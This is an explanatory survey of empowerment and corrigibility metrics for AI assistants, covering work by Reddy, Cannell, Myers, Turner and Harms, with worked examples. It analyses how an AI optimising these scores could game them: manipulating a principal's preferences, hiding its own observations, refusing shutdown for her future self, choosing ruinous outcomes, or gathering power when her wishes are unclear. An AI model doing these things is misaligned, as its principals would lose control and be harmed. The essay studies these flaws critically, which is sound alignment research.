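Even an assistant that measured influence perfectly might give a person influence she can't use. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) consider a machine that has to turn a user's signals into actions, such as an artificial limb that responds to muscle activity. Nobody has specified what the signals mean or what the user is trying to do. The paper compares this to receiving messages from an alien.

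The user's influence is I(x; s′ | s), the information that the user's command x gives about the next state s′ once you know the current state s. Shuffling the letters on a keyboard leaves this influence unchanged for the same pattern of key presses, because each key still types exactly one letter, but most people would find the keyboard very hard to use. The robot that could answer eight gestures in 40,320 equally good ways had the same problem, and a theorem from November 2026 covers such relabellings in general.

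Reddy and colleagues respond by adding a second term, I(s; x), which measures how strongly commands depend on the situation. It equals H(x) − H(x | s), the variety of the user's commands overall minus their variety within a given situation. They assume that the more intuitive an interface is, the less noisy people's commands are. A confused user presses things at random when short of time, or tries one command after another to see what works, and both raise H(x | s). They include H(x) because a user who gave up and always sent the same command would have no noise at all.

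Adding the two terms gives

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′) = I(x; (s, s′)).

The user's noise, H(x | s), cancels out of the total. The new term subtracts it, but the influence term adds it back, because an accidental key press changes the next state as much as a deliberate one.

Suppose a screen shows one of four letters, each equally often, and a woman has to type it. She always gets it right on a familiar layout, but on a shuffled one she hits one of the three wrong keys at random 30% of the time. The table gives the scores in bits, first for a keyboard that registers every press and then for one that loses half of them.

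| Layout | Screen to command, I(s; x) | Command to result, I(x; s′ given s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, all presses register | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuffled, all presses register | 0.64 | 1.36 | 2 |
| Familiar, half the presses lost | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuffled, half the presses lost | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.32 |

The two layouts score the same when the keyboard is reliable. The familiar layout scores higher only when some presses fail to register, because a predictable user's command can still be inferred from the screen. So the combined score penalises confusion only when the environment makes commands hard to tell apart by their effects, or when confusion leads people to use fewer commands. It doesn't help with the case that motivated it, a keyboard on which every key works.

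Another weakness of the assumption about noise is that commands also look noisy when they express a wish that the machine can't observe. If two people in the same situation want different things, their commands will differ, and that difference raises H(x | s) just as a slip of the finger does.

The experiments went better than this arithmetic might suggest. Reddy and colleagues first applied their score to records of earlier studies, over 540,000 time steps in which people had typed by looking at buttons, steered a simulated robot arm with their eyes or played Lunar Lander. In four of the five datasets, the score rose with how well the users had done. The average rank correlation was 0.43, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

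In one set of Lunar Lander games, the relation was at first strongly negative. The software prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced her influence over the next instant but increased her influence over the rest of the game. When Reddy and colleagues replaced the next state with the state at the end of the game, the relation became positive. They knew to make this change because they had the players' real results. Without such results, a designer has to know whether users want to control the next moment or the final outcome, and Reddy and colleagues call this the primary limit on their method's generality.

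They then had 12 people steer a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. In one half of the session, each person used five random rotations for ten rounds each. In the other half, the software tried up to 30 rotations, chosen to maximise the score, also for ten rounds each. Within half an hour people were reaching targets much faster than with random rotations, and across all users and rotations the correlation between score and performance was 0.87. The correlation may be partly due to people getting stuck. Those using awkward rotations sometimes ended up against the edge of the screen, where different commands have much the same effect, and this lowers the score.

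The software tended to settle on a rotation of either 0 or 180 degrees. A reversed mouse is easy to learn, and one participant described imagining the opposite of the normal movement. A quarter turn was the hardest. Most people would rather have a normal mouse than a reversed one, but the score did not distinguish between them. Participants noticed that the system improved over time (5.83 against 3.33 on a seven-point scale), but their sense of being in control rose only from 4.08 to 4.92, a difference that could have been due to chance.

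In a final experiment, Reddy played Lunar Lander using hand gestures in front of a webcam. After 200 games, the software had found a mapping from his gestures to the thrusters that let him usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. This shows that the method can find workable controls where no obvious ones exist, though the only player tested was its inventor.

### The argument over "almost all we need"

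The experiments so far concerned games and grids. In his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell made the much larger claim that a safe AI of human ability or beyond doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because it can simply empower us.

Cannell's case starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals want many of the same means. Being alive, healthy, knowledgeable and rich helps whether you want to write symphonies or cure malaria. Cannell argued that the further ahead agents plan, the more similar their best plans become, and that in the limit the best plan for almost any goal is also the best plan for gaining options. He thought it hopeless to predict what people will value in a thousand years, since errors accumulate and values change, but argued that options will be useful to them whatever they come to want. He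 also argued that most technical objections to an AI that empowers people apply equally to one that seeks power for itself, so anyone who fears a power-seeking AI should take the idea of an empowering one seriously. He counted the experiments of Franzmeyer and colleagues as an early test.

Franzmeyer and colleagues had relied on the same idea, using a theorem by Alexander Turner and others. Under the theorem, if one branch of the future contains a copy of everything in another branch and more, the best plan for most possible goals takes the larger branch. They note that this isn't guaranteed for any particular goal. The larger branch may therefore not be best for a person with a specific goal, such as landing a spacecraft.

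Critics replied that people want fun, friendship and relief from suffering for their own sake, even if evolution gave us these desires because they tended to bring power. An AI that valued only our power would want us to have money but not spend it, and might even prefer to change us so that we never wished to spend it. One critic imagined a system of automatic contracts that handled cooperation better than trust and friendship do. If an AI installed this system and removed our capacity for friendship, we would be more empowered but worse off.

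Cannell answered that an AI can't empower you without preserving you, which limits how far it may alter your mind, and that it has no reason to change your long-term aims. He added that much of what we call fun comes from curiosity and growing mastery, which empowerment would favour anyway. The critics objected that the AI would push against a limit on how much it may change us, and they wanted an AI that cared about friendship to begin with. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cannell conceded that an AI built to empower you would keep you alive and wealthy but might not care about your pain as much as you would like.

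The hardest case was a person who decides to die after a very long life. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so the AI would oppose the decision. Cannell counted this in the theory's favour, arguing that people who want to die would nearly always prefer relief from their suffering instead, if they could have it. A critic pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia, and thought it was the right choice in some situations.

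Cannell accepted more of the objection about time. The convergence he relied on holds only for agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present, and people don't. For someone who discounts a steady stream of benefits by 5% a year, the first ten years account for 40% of its total value. At 1% a year, they still account for nearly 10%. He therefore proposed using empowerment for the long term and a learned model of people's wishes for the short term. He expected the short-term wishes to be much easier to learn, and said this combination was the reason for the "almost" in his title.

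One commenter cited the hovering copilot as evidence that empowerment is not a safe thing to maximise. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. A real pilot has limited fuel and years of life ahead of her, so landing safely would leave her with the most options. Cannell is right about the pilot, but his argument depends on landing leading to more options later, which may not be true of spending an evening with a friend or using one's savings for a last voyage. The commenter also doubted that anyone could choose the cut-off between short and long term well. If it comes too early, the assistant is short-sighted, and if it comes too late, the assistant never lets you use up any options.

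Cannell suggested that an AI could maximise our empowerment at a fixed date, say 2048, and be indifferent to how we used it afterwards. His main critic agreed that this would remove the AI's motive to stop us using it after 2048. Before then, though, the AI would still have a reason to make us conserve it.

Another objection was that an AI can't measure a person's influence until it has decided what counts as the person and what counts as her actions. One can describe a human being as a body, as a body together with its clothes and phone, or as a collection of atoms obeying the laws of physics, and each description gives a different measure. Cannell replied that an AI modelled on the brain would recognise people as agents much as we do. The critic partly accepted this, and no longer thought that failing to identify the person was the main danger.

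But identifying the person correctly doesn't fix the measure. Another commenter imagined an AI that forces a man to sit in front of a box, which encrypts whatever he does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. He has enormous influence but no idea which action leads to which outcome, the same problem as with the shuffled keyboard. Cannell's essay had described a related problem. Some string of characters that you could type right now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and channel capacity counts that as part of your influence even though you will never find the string. He thought a realistic version would have to count only what a person could feasibly work out how to do. That change would also deal with the box, but it requires a model of what the person knows and how they think, and empowerment was attractive partly because it avoided such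 models.

Cannell also accepted that people care about one another, so empowering one person would not fully serve even her own values. He proposed empowering humanity, or agents in general, but did not settle how to combine their separate scores. Experiments from the period offered little guidance because, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out, they involved one assistant and one user, or treated everyone else as an adversary.

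## 2024: measuring the influence people actually exert

Cannell had suggested counting only the influence that a person could feasibly work out how to use, which takes a model of what she knows. In 2024 Vivek Myers and four co-authors proposed counting the influence she does use, which takes only a record of her behaviour. Their paper, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, calls this quantity effective empowerment and defines it as

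Σₜ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ),

averaged over the ways events might go. Aₜ is the single action the person takes at step t, Sₜ is the state at that step, and S⁺ is the state at some random later time. The discount γ does two jobs. It makes distant steps count for less, and it sets how far ahead S⁺ tends to lie, which is about ten steps on average if γ is 0.9.

This sum assumes that the person chooses as she usually does, now and afterwards, and that the assistant responds as it usually does. Unlike channel capacity, it involves no maximisation. This is partly for convenience, because an assistant can observe how she behaves but not how she would behave if she were trying to have as much influence as possible. Myers and colleagues also hoped that this approach would help people reach "the desired states, not all states". People mostly act to get what they want, so an option that nobody uses should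 add nothing to the sum.

Effective empowerment deals with some of the earlier cases. If the hospital patient never taps the table, her eight-colour lamp adds no effective empowerment. The string of characters that would give you billions in cryptocurrency adds none either, since you will never type it. But the measure still counts the influence of the man whose every movement decides the fate of the universe through an encrypting box, because he can't help moving.

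### Learning the score by matching

To calculate effective empowerment directly, one would need the probability of every later state, both with and without knowledge of the person's action. When the state is an image, there are far too many. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to produce three representations, each a list of numbers:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the situation together with the assistant's action and the person's action.
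- φ′(s, a_R) represents the situation and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The networks learn by matching. They receive N situations from past play and N later states, one of which really did follow each situation, and have to work out which belongs to which. Their score for a possible match is the inner product of the two lists, which one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If xᵢ stands for the i-th situation and yᵢ for the state that followed it, training maximises

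Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability that the networks give to the state that actually followed a situation, and the second is the probability they give to the situation that actually led to a state. With four candidates, each probability is 25% if all the inner products are equal, and 87% if the inner product for the right match is 3 higher than each of the others. The objective is called contrastive because it compares true pairs with false ones. The networks train on it twice, once with φ and once with φ′.

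After enough training, the inner product of φ and ψ gives the logarithm of how much more often a later state follows this situation and these actions than it occurs in general, up to a constant. The inner product of φ′ and ψ gives the same thing without the person's action. When one subtracts the second from the first, the general frequency cancels out, and the difference is the assistant's reward:

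r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R))·ψ(s⁺) ≈ log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ] + constant.

The average of this log ratio is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state. Suppose a woman at a fork turns left half the time, and each passage leads to a different room. Once you know which way she turned, the room she ends up in is twice as likely as before, so the reward is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a block closes the left passage and she ends up in the right-hand room whatever she does, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, so the assistant has a reason to move the block.

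The method doesn't require the person's goal or a simulator of the world. But the assistant has to observe her actions and learn by trial and error while she is present. Myers and his co-authors list both requirements as limitations.

### Blocks and kitchens

Du and colleagues tested their assistant, AvE, on a grid where two blocks could trap a person. Myers and colleagues repeated that test with their new method and added harder versions with five, seven and ten blocks. With two blocks, the new method earned rewards similar to AvE's but learned more slowly. On the harder grids it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Assistants that tried to infer the person's goal or reward also failed on every grid but the easiest. A version of the new method that didn't plan ahead, and raised the person's influence only at the current step, did far worse.

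The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in a cramped kitchen. The assistant received an image of the kitchen and moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens, with standard errors where the paper reports them.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
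| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. The random assistant is a better baseline here than the other two methods, because neither clearly beat it in any kitchen and both did much worse in the Cramped Room. The new method beat the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. That is a real improvement, but we can't learn much from it about how empowerment compares with reward inference that works.

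All the humans in these experiments were simulated. The cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. The cook also had a task, and the kitchen contained nothing like the patient's lamp that could divert the assistant from helping with it.

In the Coordination Ring, the assistant learned a behavior that is harder to judge. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was already nearly full. Myers and his co-authors present this as following the human's lead. It was good help if the cook had a reason for starting the empty pot, but if the cook chose that pot more or less at random, the assistant acted on a meaningless choice and left the fuller pot unfinished.

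### A theorem about reward

Myers and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect that effective empowerment helps people get what they want. They model a person who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected value), so that a higher β means more reliable choices. Their Theorem 3.1 states that for γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where E is effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and J is the reward the person gets, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals she might have. The information is in nats, of which there are 0.69 to a bit.

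In other words, J is at least (e/β)√E. If β is 4 and E is 0.25 nats, the average reward must be at least 0.34. If β is 40, the same E guarantees only 0.034, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who choose most reliably. Because this is only a lower bound, an assistant could raise it from 0.1 to 0.3 while the actual reward fell from 0.9 to 0.4.

The theorem's most important assumption for inflated influence is that the person's reward function, which represents what she might want, is drawn at random from all the ways of dividing a fixed amount of value among the states, with every division equally likely. Suppose the patient's room has sixteen states, because the operation either goes ahead or doesn't and the lamp shows one of eight colours. If the hospital decides about the operation and she controls the lamp, the best state she can reach is worth 0.17 of the total on average. If she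 decides about the operation and the lamp is stuck on one colour, the best state is worth 0.09 on average, so the average person in the theorem would rather control the lamp.

Under an assumption like this, every detail of the world is as likely to matter as any other, so almost any extra influence is influence that somebody wants. But people don't want all states equally, which was the reason for measuring their actual behaviour. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions of goals if one adds a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want, but writing that term requires knowing which states those are.

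The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from the start. The proof uses this to argue that the effect of any single action eventually fades, so an action helps predict the far future only by revealing which goal the person is pursuing. This fits a game that keeps restarting, but not an operation, which nobody can undo. The experiments also used a γ of 0.9 rather than one close to 1.

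The proof also has a gap. One step requires the information that a person's choice carries about her goal to be at most (β × expected reward / e)², but the lemma behind it gives only (β/e)², which is a weaker limit because the expected reward is at most 1. Suppose a woman has two equally likely goals and two actions, each of which achieves a different goal for a reward of 1. If β is 1, she picks the right action 73% of the time, and her choice carries 0.111 nats of information about her goal, which is more than the 0.072 the step allows. The published argument therefore doesn't establish the theorem, but the theorem makes narrower assumptions, so this example doesn't refute it.

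### Tea or coffee

Measuring actual behaviour creates a new fault, which follows from the definition of mutual information. One can write the information between her action and a later state as

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s).

The subtracted term can't be negative, so a person's effective empowerment at any step is at most the entropy of her action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) gives the same bound for a coding assistant.

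Suppose a kitchen brings a woman whatever she orders, tea or coffee. If she always orders tea, her action has no entropy and she scores 0 bits. If she flips a coin each time, she scores 1 bit. She gets the lower score when she knows what she wants, even though the kitchen serves her equally well in both cases.

She would also score 0 if the kitchen always brought her coffee. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment therefore has no direct reason to maintain things that she always uses or never uses. This is worrying for a stop button, because people hope never to press one. If the assistant's principal presses the button at one step in a thousand, it adds at most 0.011 bits per step to effective empowerment, whereas it could add up to a full bit to channel capacity.

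The patient's lamp can again score up to 3 bits if she absent-mindedly drums her fingers in all eight ways equally often. But her decision about the operation scores at most 0.29 bits if she is 95% likely to agree to it.

An assistant could raise the score by weakening a person's preferences, as with Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice. If it spoils the tea so that the woman who always orders it no longer cares which drink she gets, she orders at random and her score rises from 0 bits to 1.

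The assistant could also make the effects of passing choices last longer. Suppose the woman who flips a coin leaves a cup on the table for five steps, and after that nothing shows what she drank. With γ at 0.9, the later state falls within those five steps 41% of the time, so her choice scores 0.41 bits. Now suppose the assistant, unasked, adds a tile to the kitchen wall after every order, green for tea and brown for coffee. Her choice then scores the full bit.

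A written list of her orders would have the same effect as the tiles. In their proofs, Myers and colleagues condition on the full history of states and actions, and note that conditioning on the state alone is equivalent if the state includes that history. But if the state records her past actions, every later state shows what she did. The term H(A | S⁺, s) is then zero, and effective empowerment equals the entropy of her behaviour, whether or not her actions have any other effect.

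These consequences follow from the definition. Myers and his co-authors report no assistant that made a person indecisive or built monuments to her whims.

One defence of the measure is that people's actions may vary because their goals do. If half the residents of a nursing home want tea and half want coffee, and the assistant can't tell which resident is which, each order scores 1 bit of influence, all of it worth having. The theorem also treats a person's goal as coming from a range of possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later showed that if people pursue their goals without randomness, all the influence measured under their actual behaviour reflects those goals.

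But the coin also scores 1 bit, so the formula can't distinguish the two cases. The defence also gets weaker as the assistant gets to know people. Once its description of the situation includes who is ordering and what she likes, each resident's order is predictable and scores nothing. An assistant that knows a resident's preferences better therefore gains less by letting her have what she wants.

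### A picture that belongs to the older measure

The paper's geometric explanation makes this fault harder to see. Each action produces a probability distribution over later states, which can be drawn as a corner of a shape. Myers and colleagues describe effective empowerment as the size of this shape, which grows when an assistant clears an obstacle and the person can reach more places. Their Remark 3.1 equates mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the furthest one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

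Mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021, *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*). That average equals the largest distance only if every action she uses is at that distance. *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution* (Nakagawa, Watabe and Sabu, 2016) gives the same condition for a way of choosing actions to achieve channel capacity: every action in use lies equally far from the average, and no unused action lies further away. So the remark is true only of someone who already chooses her actions in a way that achieves capacity. The quantities for the woman ordering drinks from the reliable kitchen are as follows.

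| How she orders | Effective empowerment (average distance) | Largest distance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tea | 0 bits | infinite | 1 bit |
| Tea nine times in ten | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| By flipping a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The shape is the same in all three rows because it depends on what the kitchen can bring her, not on what she orders. It therefore suits capacity, which is about what a person could do. Effective empowerment also depends on where her habits place her within the shape, so an assistant can raise it by changing those habits without making any new outcomes available to her.

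### Children and covered clocks

Like AvE, the new method can conflict with goals that rule out other options. Myers and colleagues warn of this with the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. They don't want assistants to stand in the way of such decisions.

Counting actual behaviour reduces this conflict a little. If a couple would never have gone trekking, losing the chance to do so doesn't lower their score. But they do lose the trips they would have taken, and they may also lose much of the variety in their days, because a baby has to eat and sleep at certain times. If their evenings become predictable, their effective empowerment falls, even if they wanted evenings like that.

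The method assumes that the person and the assistant share one description of the state. Myers and his co-authors also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to earn reward without helping. In the tea example, suppose a woman always has coffee at eight in the morning and tea at four in the afternoon. An assistant that can see a clock can predict her order exactly, so she scores 0 bits. If it covers the clock and has no other way to tell the time, the two drinks seem equally likely each time she orders, and her score can rise to 1 bit.

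## 2021 to 2025: defining corrigibility by the principal's influence

A principal who hardly ever presses the stop button gains almost no effective empowerment from it. A measure of corrigibility therefore needs to count what she could do to the AI, and not only what she usually does. Alex Turner, in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), had already proposed a measure of this kind. It is the channel capacity from the person's policy now to the AI's policy later, where a policy is a rule that settles what to do in every situation:

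max over p(Hₜ) of I(Hₜ; Mₙ | sₜ, Mₜ).

Hₜ is the person's policy at time t, Mₜ and Mₙ are the AI's policies at time t and at a later time n, and sₜ is the situation at time t. The maximum covers every way of choosing among the policies that the person could think of and carry out.

Turner wanted to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. In his starting example, an AI can disable its correction mechanism and move freely between three places, or leave the mechanism alone and let people redirect the AI. If people can either leave its policy as it is or replace it with one that heads for place A, they have 1 bit of influence. If they can also install a policy that heads for place B, they have log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58.

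The measure counts influence over the AI's policy, not over its movements. An AI that jumps left whenever a person jumps left has the same policy whatever the person does, so it scores zero. Salge and Polani's copying robot would also score zero, despite doing so well on transfer empowerment.

In another of Turner's examples, a person and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue. She can also type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. If the AI disables the terminal or forces a colour on her, it gets the lowest score. If it manipulates her, it overrides her typing with some probability, and the higher that probability, the lower its score. If she is choosing among eight new policies, she has 3 bits of influence when her typing always works, but 1.5 bits when the AI overrides it half the time and keeps its old policy.

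Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because Turner assumes that the principal could still decide to ignore the AI's arguments. He distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the principal's goals still affect what she does. For example, people who have been persuaded still buy red or blue shoes depending on which color they like, while people who have been manipulated all buy red.

### Stopping and greeting

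The formula doesn't weight choices by importance, so it has the same problem as in the case of the operation and the lamp. Suppose one AI works until its principal tells it to stop, then switches to a policy of doing nothing. She can choose between two later policies, so it scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Another AI never stops, but permanently adopts one of eight conversational styles depending on how she greets it. It scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the AI she can't stop counts as more corrigible.

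Both scores also depend on what counts as changing a policy rather than following it. "Stop when told to stop" is a policy, and an AI can obey it without ever changing policy. If the principal's words count as part of the situation the AI responds to, both AIs can have fixed policies and score zero, even though their behavior is the same as before.

Turner himself listed several limits of the measure. An AI that adopted the opposite of whatever policy a person specified would score as well as one that adopted the policy she wanted. So would an AI that killed her just before making the change she had asked for, because the formula ignores any harm that comes with a correction. An AI might also persuade people to change only how it would behave in situations that never arise. Turner thought this problem would disappear if people could install any policy at all, since steering them towards a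 few harmless changes would then reduce the score. Even so, he called the measure "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

A reader, tailcalled, argued in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* that an AI maximising the score would prefer irrelevant changes. An important change might stop it from looking for further ways to let people alter it, so it would offer unimportant ones first. Because the score takes a maximum over human policies, the AI could also get credit for policies that nobody would adopt. For example, it could lock a person in a room with a computer that gives full control over the AI to anyone who enters the password, or promise to do whatever people ask if they first enter its torture chamber.

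Another reader pointed out that there are probably far more bad policies than good ones. If there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones, a free choice among the good ones counts as about 100 bits and a free choice among the bad ones as about 166. The reader suggested giving more weight to changes that people might want. Turner replied to tailcalled that he was offering an interesting measurement, not a solution.

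### Corrigibility as the only goal

Three years later, Max Harms's *0. CAST* (2024) introduced a series of essays containing a measure that does take account of what people might want. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", the proposal that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. Researchers had usually imagined a corrigible AI that also had some useful aim, such as curing cancer. Wilbin explains, in a summary of an interview with Harms, that this combination is fragile because the useful aim gives the AI reasons to resist correction. If corrigibility is the AI's only goal, it works on cancer because its principal asked it to, and stops when she changes her mind.

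Harms thinks that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down all come from one simple property, which AI models could learn more easily than the whole of human values. He hopes that an AI with most of this property would help its makers add the rest. If this succeeds, he sees misuse as the greatest danger, because a corrigible AI serves its principal whether or not she is wise.

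His measure of the principal's power needs two sets of values, v and v′, drawn at random from a fixed range of things a person might want. It compares two imagined outcomes. In outcome d, the person's action comes from v, but everything else about her, such as her body language, reflects v′. In outcome d′, her action and everything else reflect v′. Power is how much better d is than d′ by the standards of v, averaged over many draws:

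power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

The subtracted term is a baseline. It represents how well things would go for v if the person acted on unrelated values.

Harms illustrates this with a queen whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15%. Her average meal is worth 44.5. A queen with random tastes would order each dish equally often, which gives a baseline of 13.3. The queen's power is the difference, about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, her power would be about 57.

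Now suppose the servants ignore her orders, read her favourite dish from her face and bring it every time. In both imagined outcomes the servants read v′ from her face, so both terms are equal and her power is zero, even though she always gets the dish she wants. Harms makes her action and her face reflect different values in d because otherwise the formula could not distinguish servants who obey her from servants who guess correctly.

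### What happens to the lamp

Influence over outcomes that every set of values scores equally adds nothing to power, because v gives the same score to d and d′. Suppose half the value sets favour the patient's operation and half oppose it, each giving 1 to its preferred outcome and 0 to the other, and the colour of her lamp affects none of the scores. If she decides about the operation, the outcome v favours happens every time when she acts on v and half the time when she acts on v′, so her power is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she controls only the lamp, her power is zero however many colours it has.

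This depends on which values are in the range. Harms wanted simple values to be more likely, but wanting a red lamp is about as simple as wanting an operation. Suppose a share q of the value sets concern only the lamp, with each of the eight colours preferred equally often, and the rest concern only the operation. Control of the lamp then gives her a power of 0.875q, and control of the operation gives her 0.5(1 − q). An assistant that could give her control of only one would choose the lamp if q were above about 0.36.

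Power is still harder to inflate than empowerment measured in bits. If the lamp had a million colours instead of eight, her empowerment from it would rise from 3 bits to about 20, while her power would rise only from 0.875q to almost q. A person who wants one particular colour gains little from having many others available. However, calculating power requires someone to decide how likely each set of values is.

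The formula uses counterfactual values, which are values the person might have had, rather than the AI's best guess about the ones she does have. If it used the AI's best guess, an AI that knew her well would always draw the same values twice, d and d′ would be equally good, and her power would be zero whatever the AI did. The AI could then raise her power by making her less predictable. Suppose she favours the operation with probability p and opposes it otherwise, and the formula uses these real probabilities. An obedient AI gives her a power of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.095 if p is 0.95 and 0.5 if p is 0.5. The AI would gain by making her opinion less settled, just as effective empowerment rises when someone stops caring whether she gets tea or coffee. Harms removed this incentive by fixing the probabilities in advance.

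### Keeping the principal's values her own

This definition of power already excludes some manipulation. If pizza is the easiest dish to provide, an AI might pressure the queen into ordering pizza regardless of what she wanted. Her action would no longer depend on her values, so both terms would be equal and her power would be zero. The AI does better by helping her say what she wants.

But because the formula uses imagined values, it doesn't protect her real ones. An AI could change them completely without lowering her power. Harms therefore multiplied two quantities:

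corrigibility = (power with the AI acting − power with the AI doing nothing) × similarity.

Similarity compares the values the principal is likely to have if the AI acts with those she is likely to have if it does nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms suggested exp(−D) as one version, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For example, suppose the principal would be equally likely to favour or oppose an operation if the AI did nothing, and the AI's arguments make her 90% likely to favour it. D is 0.37 nats and similarity is 0.69, so the AI loses 31% of its score. It would still make those arguments if doing so increased the gain in power by more than about 45%.

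Harms acknowledged this factor's defects. It discourages an AI from teaching philosophy to its principal, because she might change her mind. It also penalises the AI for protecting her from other people's propaganda, since the propaganda would have changed her values if the AI had done nothing. In the worst case, the AI would manipulate her into holding the values the propaganda would have given her.

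One commenter objected that corrigibility was supposed to spare us from having to understand human values, but an AI can't avoid manipulating values it doesn't understand. Harms conceded that his formula requires the AI to form at least a rough model of them. He thought this was still easier than having designers specify those values beforehand.

The stop button may also fail if the AI gives equal weight to its principal's power at every moment. The AI may refuse to shut down today because she might want a working AI tomorrow, or keep carrying out an instruction she has withdrawn for the sake of her earlier self, who gave it. Harms tentatively proposed concentrating the score on the present moment. He called the whole formula "assuredly wrong" and warned against putting it at the centre of an AI's training.

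In June 2025, however, Potham and Harms listed using a formal metric as one of several possible ways to train corrigible models. Programs would learn to maximise the metric while interacting with simulated principals, and language models would then be trained on the successful episodes.

### How the formula rewards ruin

In November 2025 Harms announced that his measure of power had a disastrous flaw, which a small example can show. Suppose the principal is equally likely to have either of two sets of values. Each gives a score of 1 to its own favourite outcome, 0 to the other's favourite, and −10 to a ruinous third outcome. The AI can see the principal's action and can also infer her values in other ways.

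An obedient AI always produces the outcome most favoured by the values that the person's action expresses. A second AI obeys only if the action and the person's other signals express different values, and ruins everything if they express the same ones. The table shows how v rates the two imagined outcomes, and the difference between those ratings.

| Values drawn | Obedient AI | AI that obeys only on a mismatch |
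|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average (power) | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The destructive AI scores eleven times as high as the obedient one. When the two draws are the same, the destruction counts equally in both terms and cancels out. When they differ, the action and the other signals conflict in d, so the AI obeys and produces the best outcome under v. In d′ they agree, so the AI destroys everything, which lowers the baseline. The obedience that raises the score occurs only in the calculation. In real use, a person's actions normally come from her own values, so she would get the ruinous outcome every time.

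The AI scores higher when the ruinous outcome is worse. If both sets of values rate that outcome at −R, power is (1 + R)/2, or about 500 when R is 1,000. The formula doesn't use the principal's actual values, so the AI can't aim at what she fears most, but it has an incentive to find whatever most possible people would hate. Multiplying by similarity doesn't help, because the AI can do this without changing what she values.

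The AI also does not need to read people well. Suppose it identifies her values from her other signals with probability r, and ruins everything whenever those values seem to match her action. It then scores 10.5r − 5, which beats the obedient AI's 0.5 once r is above about 0.524, slightly better than a coin toss.

Harms had come close to identifying the problem in 2024, when he noticed that an AI could raise power by making the best outcome under one set of values as bad as possible under the others. He wrote that this needed more thought. Suppose an obedient AI can grant each wish in a way that scores −5 instead of 0 under the other set of values. The baseline falls from 0.5 to −2, and power rises from 0.5 to 3. The principal still gets what she asked for, but the AI has an incentive to deliver it in the way people with different values would like least.

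### Two attempts at repair

Harms considered dropping the baseline, so that the score is E[v(d)]. The obedient AI then scores 1 and the destructive one −4.5, which removes the incentive for destructive behavior.

But this version favours guessing when the principal's wishes are unclear. Suppose she says something ambiguous, and the AI can either wait for her to explain or start gathering money and influence on her behalf. Gathering scores 1 under eight of ten possible sets of values and 0 under the other two, while waiting scores 0.7 under all ten. Gathering has the higher average, 0.8, so the AI starts accumulating power, even though she may hold one of the two sets of values that oppose it. The AI still has a reason to give her a clear way of expressing herself, because it can do better once it knows what she wants, but Harms found this version worrying anyway.

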